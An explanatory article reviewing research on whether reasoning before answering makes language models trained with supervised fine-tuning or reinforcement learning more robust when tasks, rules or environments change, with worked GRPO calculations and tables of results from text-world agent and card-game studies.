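# Does reasoning before answering make trained language models more robust when the environment changes?

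## What is being compared, and what counts as robust

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a vast body of web pages and books, then train it again to produce useful continuations, such as answers, working programs or commands to a robot. In recent years, much of this later training has rewarded models for correct final answers while leaving them free to write out their reasoning first, and the models have learned to write a lot of it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known case. Reasoning before answering improves their results in mathematics and programming. A separate question is whether it also makes what a model learns robust, meaning that the learning still works when the tasks, rules or surroundings differ from those in training. Researchers have compared different things in trying to answer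 that question.

### Text, one token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the output after *i* steps of reasoning as the token the network gives once it has written *i* tokens of its own and read them back.

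In direct answering, a model starts its answer or action immediately after the question. In explicit reasoning (also called "thinking" or "chain of thought"), it generates other tokens first, using no special machinery, and these tokens can change the answer because they become part of the network's input.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, count tokens that affect how a grader scores the response as the answer and all other tokens as thinking. In DeepSeek-R1, a pair of special markers encloses the thinking, and only the text outside them goes to the grader. Hanna and Corrado also had eleven models add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right about 5% of the time when it had to answer at once and about 96% of the time when the experimenters put the correct running partial sums in the prompt before the answer. These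 figures show how much correct working helped the model, but not whether the model would have produced that working itself.

Some models, called hybrid models, let the user turn thinking on or off. With other models, an experimenter can get a direct answer by filling in the thinking section for the model. *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) describes filling it with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," after which the model gives its answer. In those experiments, thinking and direct answering each solved some problems that the other missed, at every level of difficulty.

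### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. The developer pairs each input with a good response, and an algorithm adjusts the network to give higher probability to each successive token of those responses. If the responses contain reasoning, the model learns to write that reasoning, including its phrasing.

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example responses. The model makes its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a short program that compares the answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek's models received 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. Such a reward doesn't directly constrain how the reasoning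 is written, which the DeepSeek team considered an advantage. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that human-written responses often omit reflection and checking that would be useful for a model to learn, so SFT may hinder the model's learning.

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model makes a group of attempts, and the algorithm gives every attempt an advantage:

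A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model makes four attempts at one problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the first attempt and 0.0625 for each of the others. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. This calculation follows *MedLoc-R1* (2026) in dividing by the group size of four when averaging, and omits the small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Dividing by three instead would give advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

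Two consequences matter for robustness. First, all the tokens of an attempt share one advantage, so the reasoning before a right answer is reinforced as much as the answer itself, even if the reasoning is muddled, because only the answer is graded. Second, if all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes almost nothing to learning, however many of its attempts were wrong. A right-or-wrong reward therefore doesn't help a model that never succeeds at a task, which is one reason experimenters often run SFT before RL.

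GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and the experimenter chooses how strong the penalty is. That choice may affect how much a model forgets, independently of whether it reasons.

### Four kinds of change

An environment here means everything a model encounters in training or testing: the tasks, its observations, the actions it can take, the rules and the scoring. The smallest change is a new task in the same environment. For example, an agent trained to buy lamps in a simulated web shop must buy shoes. Moving to a different environment is a much larger change, as when the same agent must navigate a simulated kitchen with different commands and goals. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study of agents in four text environments, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) use "out-of-domain" only for this larger change. They observe that much of the reported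 evidence that RL generalises is about the smaller one.

Tasks can also get harder or longer while the rules stay the same, as when a model trained on six-step proofs is given a twelve-step one. Or a task can look nearly the same but differ in its wording, a rule or a cue. What counts as robust then depends on the change. A robust model gives the same solution to a puzzle if someone renames the pieces, but a different one if someone changes how they move. A model that ignores small changes will pass the first test and fail the second, so doing well with one kind of change is poor evidence of doing well with another.

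### Retention and transfer

We can tell whether training helped or hurt a model in a new environment only by comparing its score there with that of the starting model, the model as it was before this training. Suppose a model trained in the web shop scores 30% in the kitchen. If the starting model scored 20% there, something learned in the shop has carried over, which is called transfer. If it scored 40%, the training has damaged an ability the model already had, and the question is one of retention, meaning how much of that ability survived.

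One starting score is not enough when the comparison involves reasoning. Suppose a team trains two copies of one model in the shop, one that reasons before each action and one that acts directly, then tests each copy in the kitchen in the mode it was trained in.

| Invented kitchen scores | Before training | After training | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Direct answering | 20% | 19% | 95% |

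The thinking copy has the higher out-of-domain score, but it has lost more, in both points and proportion. Thinking added 20 points to the kitchen score before training and 11 afterwards. The thinking copy is still the better choice for use in kitchens, but it would be false to say that thinking protected the model's abilities during training. If the team had published only the 40% starting score measured with thinking on, the direct copy would seem to have fallen by more than half, from 40% to 19%, when it had lost one point. An experiment needs the starting model's score in each mode to support a claim about retention.

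Proportions can also mislead when the starting score is near zero, because a move from 1% to 2% counts as a doubling. The difference in percentage points is safer in such cases.

Most of the scores in this literature are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Some are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and the two can rank models differently. A model that solves every problem with probability 0.2 on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. This matters for retention because pass@1 can fall when a model shows a skill less often but hasn't lost it.

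### Thinking in training, thinking at test

Training and testing are separate occasions for thinking, which makes four combinations.

| | Tested with thinking | Tested without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with thinking | The whole habit: whatever training on reasoning did to the network, plus the text written at test | What training on reasoning left in the network, with no text at test to help |
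| Trained without thinking | What text written at test can add to a model that practised only direct answers | The baseline: direct answers throughout |

Isolating an effect requires comparing two cells in the same row or column. Cells in the same row share one trained network, so a difference between their scores comes from what the model writes at test time. Cells in the same column share a test mode, so a difference comes from training. Many experiments report only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both training and test mode, so a gap between their scores could come from either.

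The top-right cell needs careful interpretation. A model that has always reasoned before acting may do badly without reasoning simply because the format is unfamiliar. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or hold back, shows how large this effect can be. With its reasoning removed, the base model intervened almost every time. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, while keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones. The content of the reasoning did matter, but less than removing it had suggested.

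Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, drop the reasoning from some of a robot model's training examples, so that the model has practiced both with and without reasoning before the test. They also train a version that gets empty "thinking tokens" in place of the reasoning. Those tokens add computation but no information, which separates the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the reasoning says.

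All of this assumes that the model stays fixed. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows how comparing different models can mislead. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 had scored about two points below chat models at emotional support, and the researchers concluded that training for reasoning had caused the gap. They then turned thinking on and off within the same models, found no effect in eleven comparisons, and retracted the claim. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) leaves the OLMo 3.1 models out of its comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes because the two versions are separate networks.

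A model with its thinking turned off has still been trained to think, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gives this as a caveat to its own results with Anthropic's Claude. Such a model belongs in the top-right cell and cannot stand in for the starting model or for the models in the bottom row.

### Why reasoning might help, and why it might hurt

Reasoning before answering might help partly because it gives the model more computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing a token, and each token of reasoning adds another pass through those layers. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer (the usual design of language model) with fixed depth and *T* steps of reasoning can solve any problem that a logic circuit of *T* gates can, provided its internal representations grow slightly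 with the input. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds more.

Reasoning steps can also be reused. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German. It can translate English into German by writing the French first, even if it has never seen an English sentence paired with a German one. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) makes the related argument that breaking a task into parts makes an unfamiliar problem more like familiar ones.

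But steps can go wrong, and errors accumulate. If each step is right 98% of the time and any error ruins the answer, a chain of twenty steps comes out right only about 67% of the time. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simplified model that must continue past the lengths it was trained on. The paper distinguishes errors that accumulate uncorrected from errors that each further step magnifies, which grow far faster.

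Learned phrasing can also fail on new inputs. A model that has learned stock sentences about shelves and shopping baskets may keep writing them in a kitchen, and then act on them. Liang and colleagues account for this in their bound on the error, which gains an extra term for each step when the inputs to the steps differ from those in training. A model may process unfamiliar input twenty times in a chain of twenty steps, but only once when it answers directly.

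## Agents trained in one text world and tested in others

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the most direct test of this question. They used RL to train a language model in one simulated world, then tested it in others with different goals and commands. In some runs the model thought before every action, and in others it answered directly. In the most striking case, after training on household chores, the thinking agent completed 30.5% of its shopping tasks and the direct agent 1.0%. The gap was much smaller in other pairs of runs, and one pair slightly favoured direct answering. Most of the agents also did worse outside their training world than the model had done before training, so thinking mainly reduced that loss.

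### Four worlds made of text

In all four worlds, a program describes the situation in text, the model replies with an action, and the program describes the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of actions.

WebShop is a shopping site. The agent gets a request, such as a small slim-fit shirt for under $30, and can take up to 15 actions to search, click through products and buy one. ALFWorld is a set of household rooms where the agent does chores such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer. It can give up to 50 commands, which are short phrases like "go to drawer 3" and "open fridge". SciWorld is a laboratory. It resembles ALFWorld but has more kinds of action and longer tasks. In one task, the agent must use the battery, wires and bulbs on a table to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, then put the substance in a blue box if it does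 and an orange box if it doesn't.

Sokoban is a puzzle on a six-by-six grid, in which the agent pushes a box onto a target. It can't pull, so a box in a corner usually stays there. The researchers described the grid as a list of coordinates because the model had hardly improved when given a matrix of symbols. In the paper's example, the player stands at row 4, column 3, with the box directly above it and the target at row 2, column 1. Five moves solve this: up, right, up, left, left. The paper also prints a sample of a model's reasoning about the position. The reasoning correctly describes the box as in front of the player and the cell beyond it as free, but the move chosen is right, into a wall. "With thinking" means only that the agent wrote out reasoning, which may be bad, as in this one sample.

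### Two starting points

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small Meta model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). It almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. This makes forgetting hard to measure there, since a score near zero can barely drop further. It also makes training harder, because a model trained with GRPO learns little from a group of attempts that all fail.

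Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They made the first, the RL checkpoint, by giving Llama 20 steps of RL in WebShop. More RL wasn't enough for the model to start learning in SciWorld, so they also made an SFT checkpoint, using 100 steps of training on examples. The examples were expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the RL checkpoint's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop, in a ratio of 19 to 3 to 1. None came from Sokoban.

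| Success before the main training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL checkpoint | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| SFT checkpoint | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |

The "out-of-domain" tests here include worlds that the agents had already practised in during preparation. For example, an agent trained in ALFWorld and tested in WebShop had practised in WebShop before, whichever checkpoint it started from. Sokoban is the only world that neither checkpoint had practised. The experiment therefore mostly tests how well agents retain earlier learning, and provides less evidence about how they cope with a world they have never seen.

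The team ran 150 steps of GRPO in a single world from each checkpoint, except in SciWorld, where they used only the SFT checkpoint. Each step used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action. The team repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged the success rates of the last four saved copies of the model, from steps 105 to 150. In the thinking runs, they prompted the model to reason step by step inside one pair of markers and then put its action inside another. In the direct runs, they turned reasoning off during training and testing.

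### With thinking and without

The largest gap appeared after ALFWorld training from the SFT checkpoint. The averages in this table are recomputed from the raw success rates.

| Trained in (from the SFT checkpoint) | Tested in | Thinking | Direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | WebShop | 30.5% | 1.0% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop and Sokoban, averaged | about 20.2% | about 3.8% |
| SciWorld | ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, averaged | about 22.5% | about 17.6% |

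The ALFWorld average excludes SciWorld because there is no direct-answer score for it. Most of the remaining gap comes from WebShop. On Sokoban, the thinking agent solved 9.8% of puzzles and the direct agent between 6% and 7%, a difference of about three points. The gap may be smaller on Sokoban because a lost agent is more likely to succeed by chance. It has only four moves to choose from, and moving aimlessly will sometimes push the box onto the target, whereas an agent in WebShop is very unlikely to buy the right product by accident.

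After SciWorld training, the thinking agent was ahead by about five points. The direct agent did slightly better in the other worlds in one case, when the agents trained in WebShop from the RL checkpoint. The thinking agent then scored 10.8% in ALFWorld, down from 25.8%, and 12.8% in Sokoban. This was also the run in which the preparation and the main training used the same world, since the RL checkpoint had come from WebShop.

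The raw success rates are safer to rely on than the paper's summary column, which gives the relative drop in out-of-domain success when thinking is off. Some drops in that column exceed 100%, which is impossible because a success rate can't fall below zero. By the raw rates, the average score was about 81% lower without thinking after ALFWorld training and about 22% lower after SciWorld training.

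The 30.5% is also somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 17.8% for what should be the same result. The higher number is probably the right one to use here, since the paper's calculation of the effect of distracting details on this agent works out only with 30.5%. With 17.8%, the gap to the direct agent would still be almost 17 points.

Liu and colleagues found mixed results from thinking in the training world, and conclude that its value lies in worlds an agent hasn't trained in. More recent work suggests why thinking may be dispensable in the training world. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, took successful attempts in WebShop and the laboratory world and deleted all the agent's reasoning after a certain turn. The model could often still produce the original next action, sometimes for several turns, because the earlier plan was still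 in its input. They then trained agents to reason only when the existing reasoning no longer sufficed. Compared with agents trained by ordinary SFT followed by RL, these agents wrote 80% fewer reasoning tokens in WebShop and 32% fewer in the laboratory world, with comparable success. These savings were measured in worlds the agents had trained in. The agents also still did some reasoning, so they had an earlier plan to refer to, unlike Liu and colleagues' direct agents.

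### How much of this is protection?

The thinking agent did not transfer its household skills to the shop, even though it scored 30.5% against 1.0%. The SFT checkpoint had scored 38.3% in WebShop before further household training, so the thinking agent had lost almost eight points. The table below shows all the thinking runs, again with recomputed averages. The rows for the RL checkpoint leave out SciWorld, where its scores were too low to be informative.

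| Trained in | Starting checkpoint | Gain in the training world | Average elsewhere, before | Average elsewhere, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | RL | +47.2 points | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| WebShop | RL | +23.6 | 19.2% | 11.8% |
| Sokoban | RL | +36.0 | 30.1% | 17.8% |
| ALFWorld | SFT | +60.6 | 23.5% | 16.8% |
| WebShop | SFT | +28.7 | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| Sokoban | SFT | +35.7 | 26.1% | 22.3% |
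| SciWorld | SFT | +20.2 | 24.8% | 22.5% |

The thinking agents' average scores all fell, as did 16 of the 18 individual scores behind them. The two that rose were both on Sokoban, by 1.5 and 0.3 points. The direct agents usually ended up lower still, so thinking was associated with a smaller loss in most comparisons. The paper acknowledges this and describes its aim as prevention.

The published scores don't show whether thinking caused the smaller loss, because they include no direct-answer scores for the starting checkpoints. If the SFT checkpoint would have scored only 2% in WebShop without thinking, the direct agent lost one point in training and the thinking agent lost eight. If it would have scored 30%, direct training removed nearly all of that ability, and thinking protected it very well.

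There is some support for the first explanation. The thinking runs were the paper's standard runs, and its prompts include instructions to reason. If the team also made the checkpoints that way, then the RL checkpoint had been trained to shop with reasoning, and the SFT checkpoint had learned from examples of it. A direct agent would then have started training at a disadvantage, in an unfamiliar format, and ALFWorld would have given it practice in that format only for household commands. On the other hand, direct training could well do more damage to a network. All of its updates go to the actions themselves, so the agent may learn to issue household commands in any environment, while a thinking agent's updates go largely to sentences about what to do next. The results above are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

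Liu and colleagues also switched thinking on or off for training and testing together, so the gap could come from thinking during either one. Testing each trained agent with thinking on and with it off would help separate the two effects, and would need no further training.

I don't think tests of one small, eight-billion-parameter model in four worlds can show how far these results generalise. The model's out-of-domain scores never rose above 40%, and its reasoning was short, at most 512 tokens per turn in ALFWorld and Sokoban and 1,024 in the other two worlds. Models that reason at greater length and make fewer mistakes might gain more from reasoning in an unfamiliar world, or they might do so well without it that the gap closes.

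### The choice of training world

How much performance the agents lost depended on the world they trained in as well as on thinking. Liu and colleagues ranked the training worlds by how well their agents did in each of the other worlds, then added up the ranks. For agents trained from the SFT checkpoint, SciWorld ranked best, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism doesn't explain this order, since Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, ranked above ALFWorld, a simulated home.

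Their proposed explanation has two parts. The first is the richness of the observations, or how much text the agent must sift through at each turn, which they measured in characters. The second is planning complexity, which they measured as the average number of actions the SFT checkpoint took over 128 attempts, counting each failed attempt as 50 actions.

| World | Characters per observation | Average actions | Sum of ranks, SFT checkpoint (lower is better) |
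|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both measures. WebShop has long pages but needs little planning, and ALFWorld needs planning but has short descriptions.

The measure of planning complexity is questionable because it counts a failure as 50 actions, so a world can score high just by being hard for this particular model. Sokoban would score about 44.0, as it did, if 14% of attempts succeeded in seven moves, which is not a long plan, and the rest failed. The four worlds also have the same order by planning complexity as by the SFT checkpoint's failure rate. Training on tasks the model usually fails may do less harm elsewhere, and long plans may have little to do with it.

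One possible reason is that agents learn less from hard tasks and so have less opportunity to forget. The researchers checked this by training for longer. After 300 steps in Sokoban, the agent trained from the SFT checkpoint had gained 68.4 points there, more than the ALFWorld agent had gained in ALFWorld. It still scored higher than the ALFWorld agent in WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%). In SciWorld, it had led by 13.0% to 10.0% at 150 steps, a result the paper highlights, but at 300 steps it scored 9.7%. So the amount learned explains some of the difference, but apparently not all of it. With only four worlds, the researchers call their evidence indicative.

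### Adding irrelevant detail

Richness is easier to test than planning, because an experimenter can add text to a world without changing its tasks. Liu and colleagues did this during training. In ALFWorld, they added sentences about extra objects, such as a greasy pan or a cracked cup. They added advertisements and unrequested products to WebShop, and rubble and broken crates at coordinates outside the room to Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. They reasoned that an agent that has to pick out relevant details would rely less on the exact look of its training world.

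Agents trained in WebShop from the SFT checkpoint benefited most clearly. Their success rate rose from 17.0% to 25.8% in ALFWorld, from 9.0% to 11.8% in Sokoban and from 13.8% to 15.5% in SciWorld. The ALFWorld score is above the 21.9% from before training, which makes it one of the few cases of transfer in the study. Agents trained in Sokoban from the same checkpoint had small gains of 0.8 points in ALFWorld and three points in WebShop, and no gain in SciWorld.

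Results from the RL checkpoint were less consistent. Training in ALFWorld with the extra objects raised the WebShop score from 15.2% to 23.8% but lowered the Sokoban score from 14.0% to 11.2%. The paper reports overall improvements of 33% to 43%, depending on the training world, but applying its formula to its raw rates gives 20% to 30%. The overall effect is still positive for every training world, and scores in the training worlds themselves fell by at most four points.

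All of these agents were thinking, so the gain from the distractions came on top of whatever thinking contributed. In the best case from the SFT checkpoint, the distractions raised the average by about 4.4 points, close to the five-point gap between thinking and direct answering after SciWorld training. Adding distractions takes fairly little effort for a similar benefit, but too little distraction has no effect and too much makes the tasks hard to learn.

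### Warming up on examples

After training in Sokoban, agents that started from the RL checkpoint lost 56% of their success in WebShop (34.4% to 15.0%), while those that started from the SFT checkpoint lost 11% (38.3% to 34.0%). After training in WebShop, agents lost 58% of their success in ALFWorld if they started from the RL checkpoint and 22% if they started from the SFT checkpoint. Seeing examples from a world beforehand seems to have helped agents keep much more of their ability to act in it.

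Few examples were needed. WebShop made up only 1/23 of the SFT mixture, and the researchers hadn't filtered out the failed attempts.

The pattern reversed on Sokoban, which had no examples in the SFT mixture. After ALFWorld training, the Sokoban score rose from 12.5% to 14.0% for agents from the RL checkpoint but fell from 14.1% to 9.8% for those from the SFT checkpoint. WebShop training produced a similar split. The SFT warm-up had slightly improved the model's Sokoban play, and the decline came during the RL that followed. These are changes of a few points in one world, so the evidence that SFT makes uncovered abilities more fragile is much weaker than the evidence that it protects covered ones.

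This complicates the case for training agents to reason before answering. Some of their apparent robustness in a new world may depend on whether earlier training examples included that world, and developers often don't publish what those examples contained.

### Other agents, other results

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with the same kind of comparison, found much less benefit. The researchers trained a model with only half a billion parameters, with and without reasoning, and then changed the task. In one task, the agents chose once between two options named after professions, one safe and one risky. They trained on a teacher and an engineer, and were tested on a librarian and a trader. The reasoning agent scored 100% and the other 81%. When the researchers reversed the payoffs, so that the names were misleading, the reasoning agent scored 68% and the other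 56%.

The advantage of reasoning disappeared for agents trained on Sokoban. When the same puzzle used new symbols, the reasoning agent solved 18.8% and the agent without reasoning solved 26.2%. Both solved under 3% on a larger grid and just under 20% in a different game about crossing a frozen lake. Neither agent had learned Sokoban well (each solved about 21%), so they had little skill to transfer.

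The reasoning agent's thinking in Sokoban also shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps of training, while the supposedly non-thinking agent wrote about 60. Wang and colleagues suspect the reward caused this decline, because it came only at the end and was the same for a lucky success as for a well-reasoned one. Their result is weak evidence against Liu and colleagues, since the two agents wrote similar amounts by the end of training. It does show that instructing an agent to think during RL doesn't guarantee that it will keep thinking at length.

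Another study avoids one of the problems above by keeping the trained agent fixed and changing only its input during the test. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a seven-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld and SciWorld, where it became very good. They then tested it in BabyAI, a grid world it hadn't trained in. Every six actions, a second model used the history to propose hidden rules that might explain recent failures and wrote a new plan, which went into the agent's input. The agent's score for progress on its tasks rose from 50.6 to 60.3 out of 100.

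Since the agent's network was the same in both conditions, the improvement must have come from the added text. This supports the idea that reasoning at test time can help a trained agent in an unfamiliar world. But the agent already wrote short thoughts, so the experiment compared some reasoning with more reasoning. The plans also came from a model that Chen and colleagues had trained specially to write them, which is much more help than an agent gets from its own reasoning.

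Agents generally do worse outside their training world, but not always. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), all the agents reasoned before acting, and the average score in unseen worlds rose slightly in eight of ten runs.

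## Card games and navigation with changed rules

Moving an agent from a household to a shop changes its goals, commands and observations, so it is hard to tell which change made it fail. A cleaner test keeps the task and changes one rule. Chu, Zhai and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). RL improved their model's performance under changed rules, while further SFT made it much worse. Neither version wrote free-form reasoning, so reasoning cannot explain the difference. When later researchers added reasoning to the SFT examples for the study's card game, most of SFT's disadvantage disappeared.

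### One hand, two rules

In the card game GeneralPoints, the player gets four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card exactly once. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the changed-rule test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards. The prompt always states the current rule.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give the example of a hand with a 1, a 3, a king and a 6. If the king counts as 10, one solution is

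(10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24

If the king counts as 13, that formula gives 33. A solution under the new rule is

(6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24

The model therefore has to read the king as 13 and then do arithmetic with a number that never appeared in training. It can fail at either step, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

The navigation task, V-IRL, uses routes through real cities. The agent follows written directions such as "First, turn right to face north." In training, it names turns by compass point, so the correct action is to turn north. In the test, it must choose from left, right, slightly left and slightly right, so the correct action is to turn right. The directions often contain both the compass point and the relative direction, so the agent only has to pick the relative direction instead of the compass point.

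### What happened to the scores

Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts images, some initial SFT. They then trained copies of this model further with either SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

| Changed-rule score | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL | RL's gain under the training rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
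| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% | +15.3 points |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% | +27.4 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% | +15.0 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% | +3.3 |

Card scores are the share of hands solved, and navigation scores are the share of individual moves that were correct. With images and the changed rule, neither method completed more than about 1% of whole routes. Chu and colleagues plotted their in-domain results as curves, and the last column comes from a summary by Jin and colleagues. When Jin and colleagues ran SFT on the card game themselves, the in-domain score rose from 25% to 76% between an early and a late saved copy of the model, while the changed-rule score fell from 16% to 5%.

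In all four rows, SFT's drop accounts for more of the final gap than RL's gain does. RL's gain on the text card game was 3.5 points, or about eight hands in a test of 234, the size Jin and colleagues used. SFT's collapse in navigation is much harder to attribute to chance. In one printed example, the SFT model answers "northwest" when the prompt permits only left and right.

### What each version wrote

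Both versions filled in a short form. The card form listed the cards, their numerical values and a formula. The navigation form gave the current observation, the instruction to follow and the action. Listing the values is a small intermediate step, but both versions did this, and the form had no room for trying out or checking formulas.

The RL and SFT models did differ in how much they practiced correcting mistakes. During RL, a checking program flagged wrong formulas, and the model could try again, up to five times per hand. The SFT examples each contained a single correct response. The test also allowed retries, which suited the RL model. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, RL's gain under the changed rules was 0.5 points with one attempt, 2.2 with three, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. Failed formulas and the checker's messages stay in the model's input, so they may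 help the model in some of the ways that reasoning would.

The team tried SFT on examples that included errors and checker messages, and the score under changed rules still fell. They concluded that SFT itself, not its data, caused the drop. But the added variety was in the mistakes, and nothing in the description suggests that the card rule varied too.

The sample prompt printed for the changed rule contradicts itself. The task description gives the new values, but the form below it still counts face cards as 10. This may be a mistake only in the printed example. If the real test prompts had the same contradiction, they gave every version of the model a reason to use the old rule.

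### When training stops

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested many checkpoints saved during training. The changed-rule score peaked early in SFT and then declined, while performance under the training rule kept improving. For Llama on the card game, the peak came at checkpoint 140 of 1,100. RL recovered much of the lost performance but seldom beat the early peak, so the researchers proposed "SFT forgets, RL recovers" as a better summary.

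Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show the pattern in numbers.

| Saved copy of Qwen | Training rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% |
| SFT checkpoint 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% |
| The same, after RL | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| SFT checkpoint 1,500 | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| The same, after RL | 67.5% | 7.7% |

RL starting from checkpoint 800 brought the changed-rule score back to exactly its early level. This was more than a recovery, because the model's score under the training rule was also more than twice the early copy's. A developer would also have trouble finding the early peak without a changed-rule test, because the ordinary training measures don't show it.

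RL from checkpoint 1,500 made performance worse. In the Llama runs, RL helped only when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues attribute this to RL needing a balanced mix of successes and failures to learn from.

They also suggest that the forgetting occurs because SFT makes the formula in the example more likely at the expense of other correct ones, whereas an RL checker accepts any formula that works. Many hands have several solutions. For the hand above, (10 × 3) − (6 × 1) works as well as the version with division.

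The timing may differ when the training examples contain long reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance outside the training domain first falls, then recovers and finally exceeds the starting model's. This suggests that stopping training early can make SFT look worse than it is, and Jin and colleagues found that stopping late can too. Comparing SFT and RL at a single stopping point therefore gives only weak evidence.

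### Prompts that never vary

If every training prompt gives the same value for a king, a model can ignore the stated value and still get every training example right. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of SFT's apparent failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which they changed the names of the four moves.

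They checked the explanation with a "fake" test, in which the prompt announced a new rule but the grader still applied the old one. A model that ignores the announcement should do well on this test. After SFT on answers alone, Llama solved 68% of the fake card hands, close to its 71% under the training rule, and none of the hands when face cards really counted as 5. Both models also scored at least 90% on the fake Sokoban test. On cards, though, Qwen solved only 1% of the fake hands and 23% of those with face cards worth 5, so it was using the new rule to some extent, and its failures need another explanation.

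Lin and colleagues then added variety to the training data by changing the values of the face cards from one example to the next, or by replacing the names of the moves with random words, and stated the current meaning in the prompt. They also used examples that included reasoning before the answer. The RL models trained under a single rule and also wrote reasoning, after a brief SFT warm-up on such examples.

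Each cell below gives Qwen's score and then Llama's, in percent.

| Card game: training | Training rule | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT, answers, varied rules | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
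| SFT, reasoning, varied rules | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
| RL, reasoning | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

The last two columns of the Sokoban table are averages, each over three tests.

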